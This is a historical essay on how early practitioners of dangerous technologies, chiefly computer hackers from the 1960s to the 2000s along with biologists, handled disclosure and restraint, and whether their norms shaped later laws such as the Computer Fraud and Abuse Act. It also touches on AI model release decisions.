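# What early practitioners of dangerous technologies did before those technologies became cheap

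## What makes a technology expert-only, and how to judge its practitioners' influence

Some technologies are dangerous well before they are easy to use. For a few years, sometimes a few decades, only a small number of skilled people can use them to cause harm, and those people decide, usually with no law to guide them, what to publish, which experiments to avoid and whom to tell. Computer hacking, recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and synthetic media have all gone through such a period since the 1960s or are still in it. Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and the worrying kind makes a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. Synthetic media are images, sound, video or text that machine learning generates or alters. The companies that build the most capable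 AI models may be in such a period now. People in AI often cite the older fields as precedents, so it matters what the early experts did and whether it made much difference to the rules that later applied to everyone.

A technology is expert-only as long as using it takes rare skill, equipment or access. It becomes cheap when tools, kits, services or models supply the skill at low cost, so that people without the skill can use the technology too. A low price isn't enough, since a free program that takes ten years to master is still expert-only. Deepfakes, which are synthetic media that show a real person doing or saying something they never did, became cheap quickly. By 2021, Hancock and Bailenson's *The Social Impact of Deepfakes* reported that they had "migrated from top computer science laboratories to cheap software platforms".

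### What keeps outsiders out

Nuclear weapons have the longest list of barriers. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists requirements including enriched uranium or plutonium, physicists and chemists, computing power, processing plants, money, institutions that can run an enormous construction project, and somewhere to test the result. Other technologies need less, but the barriers are of the same kinds: money, equipment, materials, unwritten know-how, and access, meaning permission to enter the laboratory, log in to the system or see the file. These barriers determine who could misuse the technology. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that only something like a state can build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect knowledge, whereas one person can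 exploit a flaw in banking software.

Unwritten know-how is the hardest of these barriers to see. The chemist Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge, and summed up the idea in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which can be put into words and symbols and stored in a document or a computer file. Dennis gives the example of the second US weapons laboratory, set up at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its designers had all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed, one of them so badly that the tower holding the device stayed standing. Missing know-how may not fully explain the failures, because the designers were also trying out novel materials and techniques. Dennis expects a lack of know-how to cause a determined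 weapons programme more early failures, expense and delay, but he doesn't claim it will stop one. He thinks the delay is useful because it gives governments time to think.

Money is easier to reason about, at least in computing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, write the performance p of an AI model as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the number of dollars spent on computation to train the model, f_h converts dollars into computing operations at current hardware prices, and f_a converts operations into performance with current algorithms. Both functions improve over time, so reaching any given performance costs less. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Any given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders stay ahead and tend to discover new capabilities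 first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues argue that society can prepare for a harmful capability in the time between its discovery by the big spenders and its spread to malicious or careless people. That time can shrink to nothing if a company publishes a model's trained parameters, because everyone else is then spared the cost of training. The company can't take the parameters back.

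The barriers to using a technology don't all disappear at once. *FYI* (2018), a news report in The Register, quotes the pseudonymous developer of FakeApp, an early face-swapping program, as wanting to reach people who "don't necessarily have a tech background". Users no longer had to read or write code, but they still needed an Nvidia graphics card, hundreds of pictures of the victim and several hours of training time.

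How far the need for skill disappears has long been disputed in biology. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Today laboratories buy a machine and train people to operate it. Many policy experts concluded from such changes, and from the falling price of made-to-order DNA, that amateurs would soon be able to make pathogens. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, thought this was badly overstated. They pointed to iGEM, a student competition in genetic engineering, where teams worked under senior scientists and still had to repeat failed experiments many times. One student gave up on laboratory work after a few weeks because the project was too short to learn the basics. Participants at a workshop they ran made a comparison with aircraft,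 which manufacturers build from standard parts but the general public still can't build and fly.

Both sides can be right, since copying DNA is one step and making a weapon takes many. But the argument leaves synthetic biologists with what *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes as a conundrum. Outsiders can't easily misuse the field's results while know-how still matters, but they could if the engineers made know-how unnecessary, as some promise their funders they will.

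### What practitioners can do in the meantime

While a technology is expert-only, its practitioners can act on the danger in three ways. First, they can agree on a disclosure norm, a shared rule about what to publish, to whom and when. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, break such decisions into content, timing and distribution, and note that AI researchers routinely make them for practical or commercial reasons, for instance when they publish a paper without the code. Second, practitioners can restrain their own work by not running an experiment or by pausing a line of research, which means not producing a result rather than withholding it. Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest that a field that assessed risks at the start of a project might have less to withhold at the end. Third, practitioners can warn outsiders, such as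 a manufacturer, a government or the public. Some acts do more than one of these things, such as the 1974 letter in which Paul Berg and other molecular biologists publicly asked their colleagues to put off certain recombinant DNA experiments.

After an Australian team published a mousepox experiment in 2001, scientists disagreed over whether it should have done the work or published it. To find a way to control mouse populations, the team added a gene that affects the immune system to the mousepox virus, and the modified virus killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, so people feared that somebody could defeat the smallpox vaccine in the same way. Lewis and colleagues collect the reactions. Another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that the team should never have attempted the work. Others objected only to publication. The Australian government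 supported publication, largely because another group might otherwise add such a gene to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Some experts thought the paper helped the security field because it prompted work on drugs against smallpox.

The underlying trade-off is the same for anyone who discovers a danger: will publishing it help the people who can fix the problem more than it helps those who would abuse it? Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, work through what the answer depends on. On the attackers' side it matters whether they would have found the thing out anyway, and whether they can do anything with it once they have read it. Publication therefore gives the most help to people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but not capable enough to discover it. On the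 defenders' side it matters whether they already knew, how many people will work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and how much it costs to get the solution to everyone who needs it. Software does well on these counts, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out over the internet. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, for which the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Viruses can be worse still, since for some of them nobody knows how to make a vaccine. (Where AI research belongs on this scale is a dispute of its own.)

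The answer can change as a technology gets cheaper. Some software flaws take almost no expertise to use once somebody has written an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break the software's security. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "script kiddie" case, after the hackers' name for novices who run other people's programs, and here the Goldilocks zone includes nearly everybody. Lewis and colleagues make a related point about adversaries. If there are only a few, all highly sophisticated, researchers can share an easily discovered danger widely, because the adversaries probably know about it already. If there are many unsophisticated ones, most of them may never make even an easy discovery on their own. So a disclosure norm that suited a small circle of experts may be a bad one ten years later, and Lewis and colleagues advise researchers to consider the hazard a finding will pose once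 the technique behind it is cheap, as well as the hazard today.

### Did the practitioners shape the rule?

When a group of experts adopts a rule for itself and a government later adopts a similar one, the experts may have caused the government's rule, something else may have caused both, or the resemblance may be a coincidence. Political scientists use a method called process tracing to distinguish these possibilities. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) classifies evidence by how much it can prove. Failing a "hoop" test rules a claim out, but passing one proves little. A "smoking gun" strongly supports a claim, but a claim can be true without one.

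Practitioners who acted after a rule was made can't have inspired it, so order in time is a hoop test, one that a claim of influence must pass but that doesn't prove the claim. Ricks and Liu (2018), in *Process-Tracing Research Designs*, tell researchers to draw up a timeline before they collect anything else. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for certain gain-of-function studies. Virologists had already held a voluntary moratorium on such work with H5N1 bird flu in 2012 and 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. But the National Institutes of Health, in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), attributed the government's change of mind to a "recent series of laboratory biosafety incidents" at its own facilities. On that evidence, the virologists' pause may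 have contributed a lot or almost nothing.

The evidence of influence is much stronger when practitioners' wording, institutions or people reappear in a rule than when the rule only resembles their practice. In an example from outside the four fields, President Reagan took language directly from the reports of a council of science fiction writers and aerospace professionals for the 1983 speech in which he announced a missile shield, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). That is close to conclusive evidence. Some people also suppose that Reagan liked the shield because of a death ray in a 1940 film he acted in, but the only evidence for this is the resemblance. Shared wording can still leave doubt about whether a practice worked the same way after it was borrowed. When OpenAI held back its text generator GPT-2 in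 2019, it described its policy as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. This shows that OpenAI had hackers' practices in mind, but Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the practice had the same effect in its new setting.

Something other than the practitioners' actions may better explain the rule. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies "focusing events", sudden disasters such as oil spills and nuclear accidents that draw citizens' and policymakers' attention to a problem and often lead them to demand a solution. A scandal, a victims' campaign or a film can have a similar effect. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed by President Trump in May 2025, bans posting intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. At the signing, its sponsor Senator Ted Cruz named four campaigners "whose relentless advocacy made this law possible". His statement alone is weak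 evidence, because politicians share credit freely at signings, but none of the dozens of statements about the law in the White House's *ICYMI* (2025) credits a computer scientist.

In the film *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Reagan watched it on the weekend of its release in 1983 and a few days later asked his officials whether this could really happen. A week later he was told that the problem was "much worse than you think". New America credits the episode with an overhaul of computer security at the Defense Department and with the anti-hacking law that grew into today's Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Practitioners may have mattered too, since someone who understood the computers presumably had to supply the answer Reagan got. As Collier notes in a 2019 addendum, rival explanations don't always exclude one another. A rule's timing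 may be due to a film or an accident, and its content to practitioners.

The last check is whether the rule still bound people once the technology was cheap. A norm among colleagues works on people who care what their colleagues think, and most users of a cheap tool have no such colleagues. Government rules can also miss people. The 2014 pause applied to federal money, and officials could only encourage researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. Practitioners can therefore influence a rule that ends up covering few of the people it needs to cover.

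### Two biases

Even careful checks may start from a skewed set of cases. People remember the famous acts of restraint and mostly forget the failures, including precautions that backfired. In 2013 researchers who had found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin published their work without its genetic sequence, because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. Lewis and colleagues think this may have increased the risk, since it severely limited the number of groups that could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories obtained the strain, their results contradicted the finding that existing antitoxins failed. Quiet restraint also goes unrecorded. After the mousepox paper, stories circulated of researchers who had got a surprising and possibly hazardous result, thrown out their virus stocks and published nothing. Nobody can count those cases, and secretly destroying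 a virus stock doesn't change any rule. Anyone who knows only the famous cases will probably overestimate how often experts' restraint shapes later events.

The other bias concerns disasters that never happened. Nobody has released a vaccine-resistant smallpox, which may be because the caution worked, because the feat is harder than people feared, or because nobody has seriously tried. Ricks and Liu warn that counterfactuals about what would have happened without the precautions only help researchers work out what evidence to look for, and "are not evidence per se". A separate measurement of the danger would help. The botulinum researchers' colleagues could make one because they had the strain and could try the old antitoxins on its toxin. Without such a measurement, decades of safety can't show whether the precautions worked or were unnecessary.

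## Phone phreaks and the first computer hackers, 1960s to 1988

Computer hacking is the oldest of the four fields, and some of its first practitioners broke into the telephone network. In the 1960s the American long-distance network used control tones sent over the same line as the callers' voices, and a few people worked out how to make the tones themselves. They called themselves phone phreaks, and they could place free calls and explore the network to almost anywhere in the world. This took a great deal of patience and either a good ear or some skill with electronics. AT&T's engineers had made it easier by describing the signalling system in the company's technical journal.

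*Esquire* made the phreaks famous in October 1971. John Draper, who went by Captain Crunch, told its reporter that he did it to learn about the system. Others did it for free calls or money. Steve Wozniak and Steve Jobs built and sold tone-making boxes before they founded Apple. Prosecutors charged Draper under existing wire fraud law, and he served time in prison. To fix the weakness, AT&T had to move its signals onto a separate channel, a job that began in 1976 and took well over a decade.

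### A small circle and its manners

At universities, "hacker" was a compliment. Hackers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote a time-sharing system, which let many people use a large computer at once, and deliberately left out passwords. When administrators of a neighbouring MIT computer introduced passwords in the 1970s, the programmer Richard Stallman decoded them, sent users their own passwords and suggested that they switch to a blank one, which about a fifth of them did.

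The fullest account of this circle comes from one of its members, Geoffrey Goodfellow, who worked at SRI, a research institute in California. In his testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Telecommunications Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow 1983), he defined a hacker as someone who enjoys learning how computer systems work and stretching what they can do. He had a reputation to defend, but he was frank about his own past. As a schoolboy with a second-hand terminal, he found ways around the protections of a commercial time-sharing company. In the summer of 1973 its vice president and district manager came to his parents' house, and they hired him for the summer to close the holes he had found.

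Another summer employee there gave him a scrap of paper with a telephone number and a few commands that got him onto the ARPANET, the Defense Department network that grew into the internet. Most computers on the ARPANET had guest accounts with published passwords, and he spent the summer trying them. Later he wrote to the administrator of an SRI computer and offered to improve the system in return for an account. The administrator hesitated but agreed, and eventually gave him full control of the machine.

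Goodfellow told the subcommittee that a break-in required access (a terminal and a modem), skill with the particular kind of computer, and information, such as a telephone number or a flaw in the software. In what he called "the good ol' days", few people had the skill and the information. Those who did had an informal code of exploring, doing no damage, and sharing what they learned with people who had shown they were good enough. Nobody knows how often they broke the code. Goodfellow had broken into a company's computers himself. He sorted other intruders into "unsavory" hackers, who wanted to learn, and vandals, whom he didn't consider hackers at all, so his definition of a hacker excludes most people who did damage.

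The available statistics are poor evidence about hackers. Donn Parker, a computer crime specialist who also worked at SRI, had a file of 1,100 cases, but most had come to light by accident, and most of the offenders had permission to use the computers they abused. He told Congress that there were no valid figures. Roberts (1983) noted in a White House memo that the FBI had no accurate figures either.

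The military also paid people to break into computers. In the early 1970s an Air Force team tested Multics, a time-sharing system whose designers had taken unusual care over security, and found ways to take control of it. Two of the testers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, wrote up the results in 1974 and warned that an attacker could hide a secret entrance in the tools programmers use to build software. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, made that idea famous ten years later and credited an Air Force document for it.

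### The Ware report

Official warnings began before any of this. At a computer conference in April 1967, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, described how outsiders could eavesdrop on shared computers or steal files from them. In *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware (1967) also asked whether a foreign government's spies might take an interest in a computer network. That October the Pentagon's research agency set up a task force on the problem, chaired by Ware. Its members included people from the CIA, the National Security Agency, defence contractors, IBM and MIT.

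The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware report. Until then the military had protected computers mainly by isolating them in guarded rooms. This didn't work for time-sharing, because users could be at terminals hundreds of miles away. The task force ranked systems by how hard they were to secure. The easiest ran one job at a time and had no remote users. The hardest let people write and run any program they liked from remote terminals, which was what made time-sharing attractive.

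The Pentagon then classified the report as Confidential, although the task force had said that the text held "no information not available in a well stocked technical library". The worry was that readers might mistake the recommendations for official policy because government officials had taken part. Ware wrote in a foreword to the 1979 reissue that the classification had kept the report from most of industry and from civilian agencies. The Pentagon declassified it in October 1975, but RAND didn't publish it widely until 1979. Ware (2000) said that the report "launched computer security" within the Defense Department and eventually elsewhere.

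In the meantime, there were two bodies of knowledge about how to break into computers, and the owners of ordinary systems had access to neither. Insiders told one another about flaws. *The Beginning Wasn't Full-Disclosure*, a reconstruction by the security blogger flyingpenguin, describes a long period of secret trading, with public discussion starting only around 1984 on Usenet, an early network of online forums. The account is based on recollection and there are few documents to check it against, though Goodfellow's scrap of paper is consistent with it.

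The evidence that secrecy caused these later security failures is weak. In October 1983, sixteen years after his first warning, Ware told Congress that most computers still let strangers guess passwords without limit. That same year, teenagers got into a computer at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory that had never changed the password printed in the manufacturer's manual. The laboratory's staff could presumably have read the Ware report at any time.

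### The 414s and WarGames

The intruders at Los Alamos were the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee named after the city's telephone area code. They reportedly explored more than sixty systems before the FBI traced them in the summer of 1983. Another of these systems belonged to the Memorial Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital in New York. By this time hacking was becoming more accessible. Parker repeated an estimate that Americans had 600,000 computers at home, at least 120,000 of them with modems. Hackers posted telephone numbers and passwords on "pirate" bulletin boards, which anyone with a modem could dial into, so newcomers no longer needed to get them from someone they knew.

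Neal Patrick, the 414s' 17-year-old spokesman, testified to a House subcommittee on 26 September 1983. Goodfellow counted at least sixteen video cameras in the room, and the staff showed a clip from *WarGames*. Patrick said that the group had mostly used passwords that nobody had changed, and that common sense would have kept them out. They had also created an account at Los Alamos named "Joshua", after the password in the film. Patrick told Representative Bill Nelson that he first questioned whether the hacking was ethical "once the FBI knocked at my door".

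Ware and Parker told the House Subcommittee on Transportation, Aviation and Materials that employees were a bigger danger than hackers. The subcommittee agreed in *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), finding that the greatest threat came from people with permission to use the system, despite what the media said. It recommended a national commission, more research and better training. It also credited Parker with a warning that information and skill were spreading "to an ever-increasing number of individuals and institutions". The same passage appears almost word for word in the written testimony of Goodfellow, a former intruder. Parker and Goodfellow were colleagues, so one may have borrowed from the other, or the staff may have mixed them up.

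### Who shaped the law

The push for a federal hacking law began before the 414s and *WarGames*, although BRG's *Nervous System*, a consulting firm's history column, credits the 414s with bringing the law about and other writers credit the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a federal bill in 1977, and Florida and Arizona passed the first state computer crime laws in 1978. *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) is the record of a hearing that the House Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights held on Nelson's bill in September 1982, nine months before the film came out.

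None of those bills became law, but Congress passed one sixteen months after the release of *WarGames*. Representatives introduced six computer crime bills in 1983, according to *Attacks on computers*, a Los Alamos summary. The House committee behind the 1984 statute wrote that the film gave "a realistic representation of the automatic dialing and access capabilities" of home computers, as quoted in *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, a reference article. The committee couldn't measure the problem but wrote that the potential "in the future is immense", as quoted in *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*, an encyclopedia entry. The film and the teenagers seem to explain the law's timing quite well.

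The 1984 statute was narrow. It made it a felony to get classified information from a computer without authorisation, and a misdemeanour to get at financial records or to trespass in a government computer. Congress widened it two years later with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and there is a good record of whose testimony influenced the new law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) first cites an American Bar Association survey in which over half of 283 respondents reported being victims of computer crime, though the association had approached about 1,000 organisations and victims were probably more likely to reply. It then cites the 414s, who could have altered the radiation doses of cancer patients but did not. The committee added an offence of tampering with medical records in a way that could affect someone's care, very probably because of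 that case. The committee also banned trafficking in passwords, after complaining about the pirate bulletin boards.

Much of the remaining detail came from prosecutors. The Justice Department had asked for two of the earlier bills, and it worried that the 1984 wording might oblige it to prove that an intruder had used or changed something. The committee rewrote the clause so that getting into a government computer was enough. Partly because Senators Charles Mathias and Patrick Leahy were concerned about whistleblowers, the committee exempted employees who looked at files in their own department without authorization. The trespass offence therefore left out many of the insiders whom Ware and Parker had called the greater threat. There were sensible reasons for this, and other clauses still covered employees who committed fraud, but the experts' main warning had little visible effect on whom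 the new offence covered.

Hackers' norms had even less effect. Goodfellow had advised organisations that caught an intruder to ask "Is it helpful or useful for you to do this?" instead of "Are you authorized to do this?", but the Act makes authorisation the test. Many insiders wanted a law, however. Goodfellow called for explicit criminal statutes and compared intruders to people who walk into a house because the door is open. Thompson made the same comparison in a 1984 lecture, and said that only gaps in the criminal code had saved the 414s from serious prosecution.

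Public alarm may not deserve all the credit, because the writers of *WarGames* had consulted Ware about whether their plot was plausible. Kaplan (2016), drawing on interviews and Reagan's papers, traces the first national directive on computer security to questions Reagan asked his advisers about the film in front of sixteen members of Congress. Ware's warning probably had more influence through the film than in its first decade as a report.

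### The Morris worm

The first big test of the 1986 Act involved an insider, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell whose father was a senior scientist at the National Security Agency. Morris knew the usual way to report a flaw, since he had written a technical paper on a weakness in Unix networking while working at Bell Labs in 1985. In October 1988 he instead began work on a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was by releasing it. The worm got into computers through two software bugs, through arrangements by which computers trusted one another's users, and by guessing passwords.

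Morris meant the worm to spread widely and use little computing time. It would check whether a computer already had a copy and, if so, stay out. He realised that programmers could protect their machines by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. After he released it on 2 November 1988, it checked the same computers far more often than he had expected, and copies piled up until computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres slowed to a halt or crashed. He and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

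The usual estimate is that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, later wrote that he was there when someone arrived at this figure by guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected ten percent of them. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* says several thousand, which is about as precise as the evidence allows. Estimates of the cleanup cost ran from $200 to more than $53,000 per site, a range too wide to give a useful total.

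Morris's stated purpose is open to question. He released the worm from MIT to hide that it came from Cornell, and he made it hard to detect and kill. A demonstration doesn't obviously need these measures, although a worm that administrators could stop in an hour wouldn't have demonstrated much. Nothing in the court's account suggests that he wanted to destroy data or make money, and his attempt to stop the worm suggests that the crashes horrified him.

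None of this mattered to the verdict. A jury convicted Morris, and in May 1990 the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The judges noted that Congress had put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm in the 1984 statute, but had put "intentionally" before only the access in 1986, and they concluded that intending the access was enough. Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorisation, since he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges rejected this because he had exploited holes in the mail program rather than using it as intended. Under the hackers' code, intent separated exploring from vandalism, but after the 1991 ruling an intruder who caused $1,000 of damage by accident was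 guilty of the same offence as one who did it on purpose.

The practitioners had more say over the worm's other consequence, a permanent emergency team. During the outbreak, programmers at several universities took the worm apart and passed around fixes, but there was no central place to call, and some sites had disconnected themselves from the network that carried the fixes. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid for a team at Carnegie Mellon University, the CERT Coordination Center, to take reports of flaws and emergencies and pass them to people who could act on them. Its staff were computer specialists who kept the old circle's habit of not telling everybody. They dealt privately with the makers of the software and published as little detail as they could. By 1993 some people had lost patience with this and started a public mailing list to publish the flaws themselves.

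## How hackers' disclosure rules became standard practice, 1989 to 2026

Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list for security flaws, on 5 November 1993. Before that, system administrators had two poor ways to learn about flaws. They could wait for an advisory from CERT, the emergency team at Carnegie Mellon, or try to get onto a private mailing list. The best known private list, Zardoz, began in 1989, and its last issue on record dates from 1991. According to Duo, its more cautious members only hinted at the bugs they had found. Some subscribers thought the list was useless without full details, while others worried that the details would reach the wrong people. Hackers in Australia were indeed hunting for copies of the archive.

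CERT's advisories were similarly frustrating because an administrator might learn from one that a program had a flaw, but not enough to check for it or repair it. The first archived post on Bugtraq discussed an advisory that CERT had just issued, and a mathematician at the University of Florida thanked the writer for "exactly the information I wanted to see without a bunch of legal noise". In *From subversives to CEOs*, Goerzen and Coleman describe people with NASA addresses arguing on the list with hackers who wrote from private machines. Chasin told new subscribers that the list was for preventing the use of security holes, not for breaking into systems, but anyone could read it.

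### The argument over publishing

Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a flaw to everyone at once. Its supporters on Bugtraq assumed that intruders were already trading flaws among themselves, so publication mostly helped the people who ran the machines. They also wanted to put pressure on software companies, which could leave a privately reported flaw unfixed for months because break-ins mostly hurt customers. Opponents replied that publication armed attackers, and that threatening a company with it was close to extortion.

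Microsoft was the hackers' favourite target. In March 1997 a programmer named Jeremy Allison released a tool that let anyone with administrator's rights copy the scrambled passwords off a Windows NT machine, and Microsoft answered that the problem was "not a security flaw". That July some of its employees met three of its loudest critics for dinner in Las Vegas. One critic found the meeting encouraging, but another, Peiter Zatko, known as Mudge, said he had nearly walked out after seven minutes. The hackers kept publishing, and by 2002 Bill Gates had declared security the company's "highest priority" and Microsoft was hiring hackers. Goerzen and Coleman give the hackers' campaign much of the credit for this change, but two large worms also spread through Microsoft's products in 2001 and probably influenced the timing at least as much.

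Marcus Ranum, who ran a security company, forcefully criticized full disclosure in a speech at the Black Hat conference in 2000. He urged researchers to keep flaws secret and stop writing attack tools. He thought published exploits gave tools to unskilled "script kiddies", whose attacks made serious attackers harder to notice.

Weld Pond, a member of Zatko's hacker group, the L0pht, answered him in *Do security holes demand full disclosure?* on ZDNet. He accepted that secrecy would mean fewer script kiddies, but argued that they would be replaced by attackers who could find or buy their own flaws and use them unnoticed for months. He also wrote that Microsoft and Lotus had lately taken no more than two weeks to fix flaws the L0pht reported, while researchers who never meant to publish told him they got a very different response. This is secondhand evidence, and the L0pht was famous enough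 that a company might have hurried anyway. Weld Pond acknowledged that publication didn't stop programmers from repeating old mistakes or get users to install patches. He said that most researchers by then told the vendor first.

### SATAN and ready-made attacks

Ranum's complaint would have made less sense in 1989, when an intruder usually needed either the skill to write an exploit or a friend who had it. In April 1995 Dan Farmer, a former member of CERT's staff, and the Dutch programmer Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that checked a whole network for well-known flaws, displayed the results in a web browser and explained how to fix each problem. It didn't break in, but it gave novices a list of weaknesses to exploit. Newspapers compared the release to handing out guns, and Farmer lost his job at Silicon Graphics. The expected wave of break-ins didn't come. In late 1996 Farmer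 scanned about 1,700 prominent sites, including banks and newspapers, without asking their owners, hardly any of whom noticed. He judged that more than 60% of the sites had serious holes.

Published exploits did more harm than the scanner. The website Attrition kept copies of web pages that vandals had defaced. Brian Martin, a security engineer who worked on the collection, studied eight flaws whose exploits were published between January 1999 and August 2000. In USENIX's *A Note on Security Disclosures* (2000), he compared the daily number of defacements in the two weeks before each release with the four weeks after it. Defacements usually rose, though sometimes only after a delay because the first version of an exploit was hard to get working.

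The comparison overstates the effect, because Martin had picked flaws that stood out and defacements were growing anyway. His figures for the summer of 2000 are better evidence. When two exploits for Linux, the free operating system, came out, gangs that had been vandalising Windows machines switched to Linux, and Windows defacements dipped. Publication clearly influenced what the gangs attacked, but if they were changing targets, part of each spike was vandalism that would otherwise have hit other systems. Martin also doubted that defacements measured the worst harm, since intruders sometimes passed an unpublished exploit around for a year while avoiding attention.

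Economists later measured both effects with better data. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang estimated in 2010 that a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times once a flaw was public. The campaigners were right that publication made companies release patches faster. In a 2006 study of attack records, Arora, Telang and Anand Nandkumar found that a patch for a previously unknown flaw set off a burst of attacks, presumably because attackers learned of the flaw from the patch. Nobody has a good estimate of how many quiet break-ins publication prevents, and the argument between Ranum and Weld Pond can't be settled without one.

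### Hackers write rules

On 19 May 1998 seven members of the L0pht testified to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, using their hacker names. Mudge told the senators that any one of the seven could make the internet unusable within half an hour. The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, and Senator Joseph Lieberman later sponsored a law, passed in 2000, that required federal agencies to run security programmes and submit to yearly reviews. Their testimony may have helped, but government auditors had been giving the committee similar warnings. The law did not regulate software makers, whom the L0pht had blamed for much of the problem.

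Hackers had more influence over the procedure for reporting a flaw. In 1999 a group called the Nomad Mobile Research Centre promised vendors up to a month's notice before it published. In 2000 a hacker who went by Rain Forest Puppy posted RFPolicy to Bugtraq, partly because vendors kept complaining that nobody had given them a chance or that there was an unwritten rule about notice. RFPolicy gave a vendor five working days to reply to a report, and if it didn't reply, the finder could publish. The vendor didn't have to fix the flaw in that time, but it did have to stay in touch. Rain Forest Puppy had already published a flaw without such a rule. That advisory is on Martin's list of eight, and Martin blamed the flaw for a large share of the defacements in the months that followed.

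That October, CERT announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not the vendor had a fix. People on Bugtraq had been calling CERT too secretive for seven years, so the hackers very likely contributed to the change.

Microsoft wanted researchers to publish less detail about security flaws. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected 359,104 computers in under fourteen hours, and Nimda followed in September. In October Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, published an essay against what he called "information anarchy". He argued that worm writers were copying published exploits, and that administrators could protect themselves without knowing how an attack worked, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Code Red was an awkward example for him, because Microsoft had released the patch a month before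 the worm appeared and the owners of the infected computers hadn't installed it.

Within weeks Microsoft and five security firms said they would hold back exploit details for thirty days after announcing a flaw. One of the five was @stake, which the L0pht had joined in 2000. In February 2002 Weld Pond, now writing as Chris Wysopal of @stake, submitted a draft called *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process* to the internet's main standards body with Steve Christey of MITRE, the contractor that maintains the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. Under the draft, vendors were to acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within thirty. Members of the standards body objected that the body dealt with technical protocols, not people's behaviour, and the two men withdrew the draft. An industry group that included Microsoft and @stake published similar guidelines the following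 year.

Not everyone followed the disclosure rules. In 2002 people who distrusted the new arrangements started a mailing list named Full Disclosure. The same year, Symantec, a security vendor, bought the company behind Bugtraq. A few supporters of publication had second thoughts. David Litchfield had shown exploit code for Microsoft's database software at Black Hat in 2002. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected 75,000 machines within minutes, and he realised that its author had probably used his code as a template. He said that publishing sample code might sometimes do more harm than good.

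### Paying for flaws

Under RFPolicy, a person who found a flaw did unpaid work for a company that might not be grateful. Bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, partly solved this problem. Duo's *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*, an oral history, traces them to 1983, when the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system. Netscape paid for security flaws in its browser in 1995, and Mozilla began offering $500 for serious ones in 2004. Mozilla's staff argued over why they should pay people who found bugs but not the volunteers who wrote features. Lucas Adamski, who ran security engineering there, answered that only the bugs had a black market. By 2012, brokers were selling iPhone exploits to governments for $100,000 to $250,000.

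Other companies acted as middlemen. iDefense, and later the Zero Day Initiative, bought flaws from hackers, passed them to the vendors and gave their own customers early protection. The Zero Day Initiative also paid for exploits shown at Pwn2Own, a contest that began in 2007. Charlie Miller once arrived with two exploits for Apple's browser and learned that he could win with only one. He did not want to sell the other to criminals and saw no personal benefit in telling Apple, so he kept it for a year, leaving Apple's customers exposed, and won the next contest with it.

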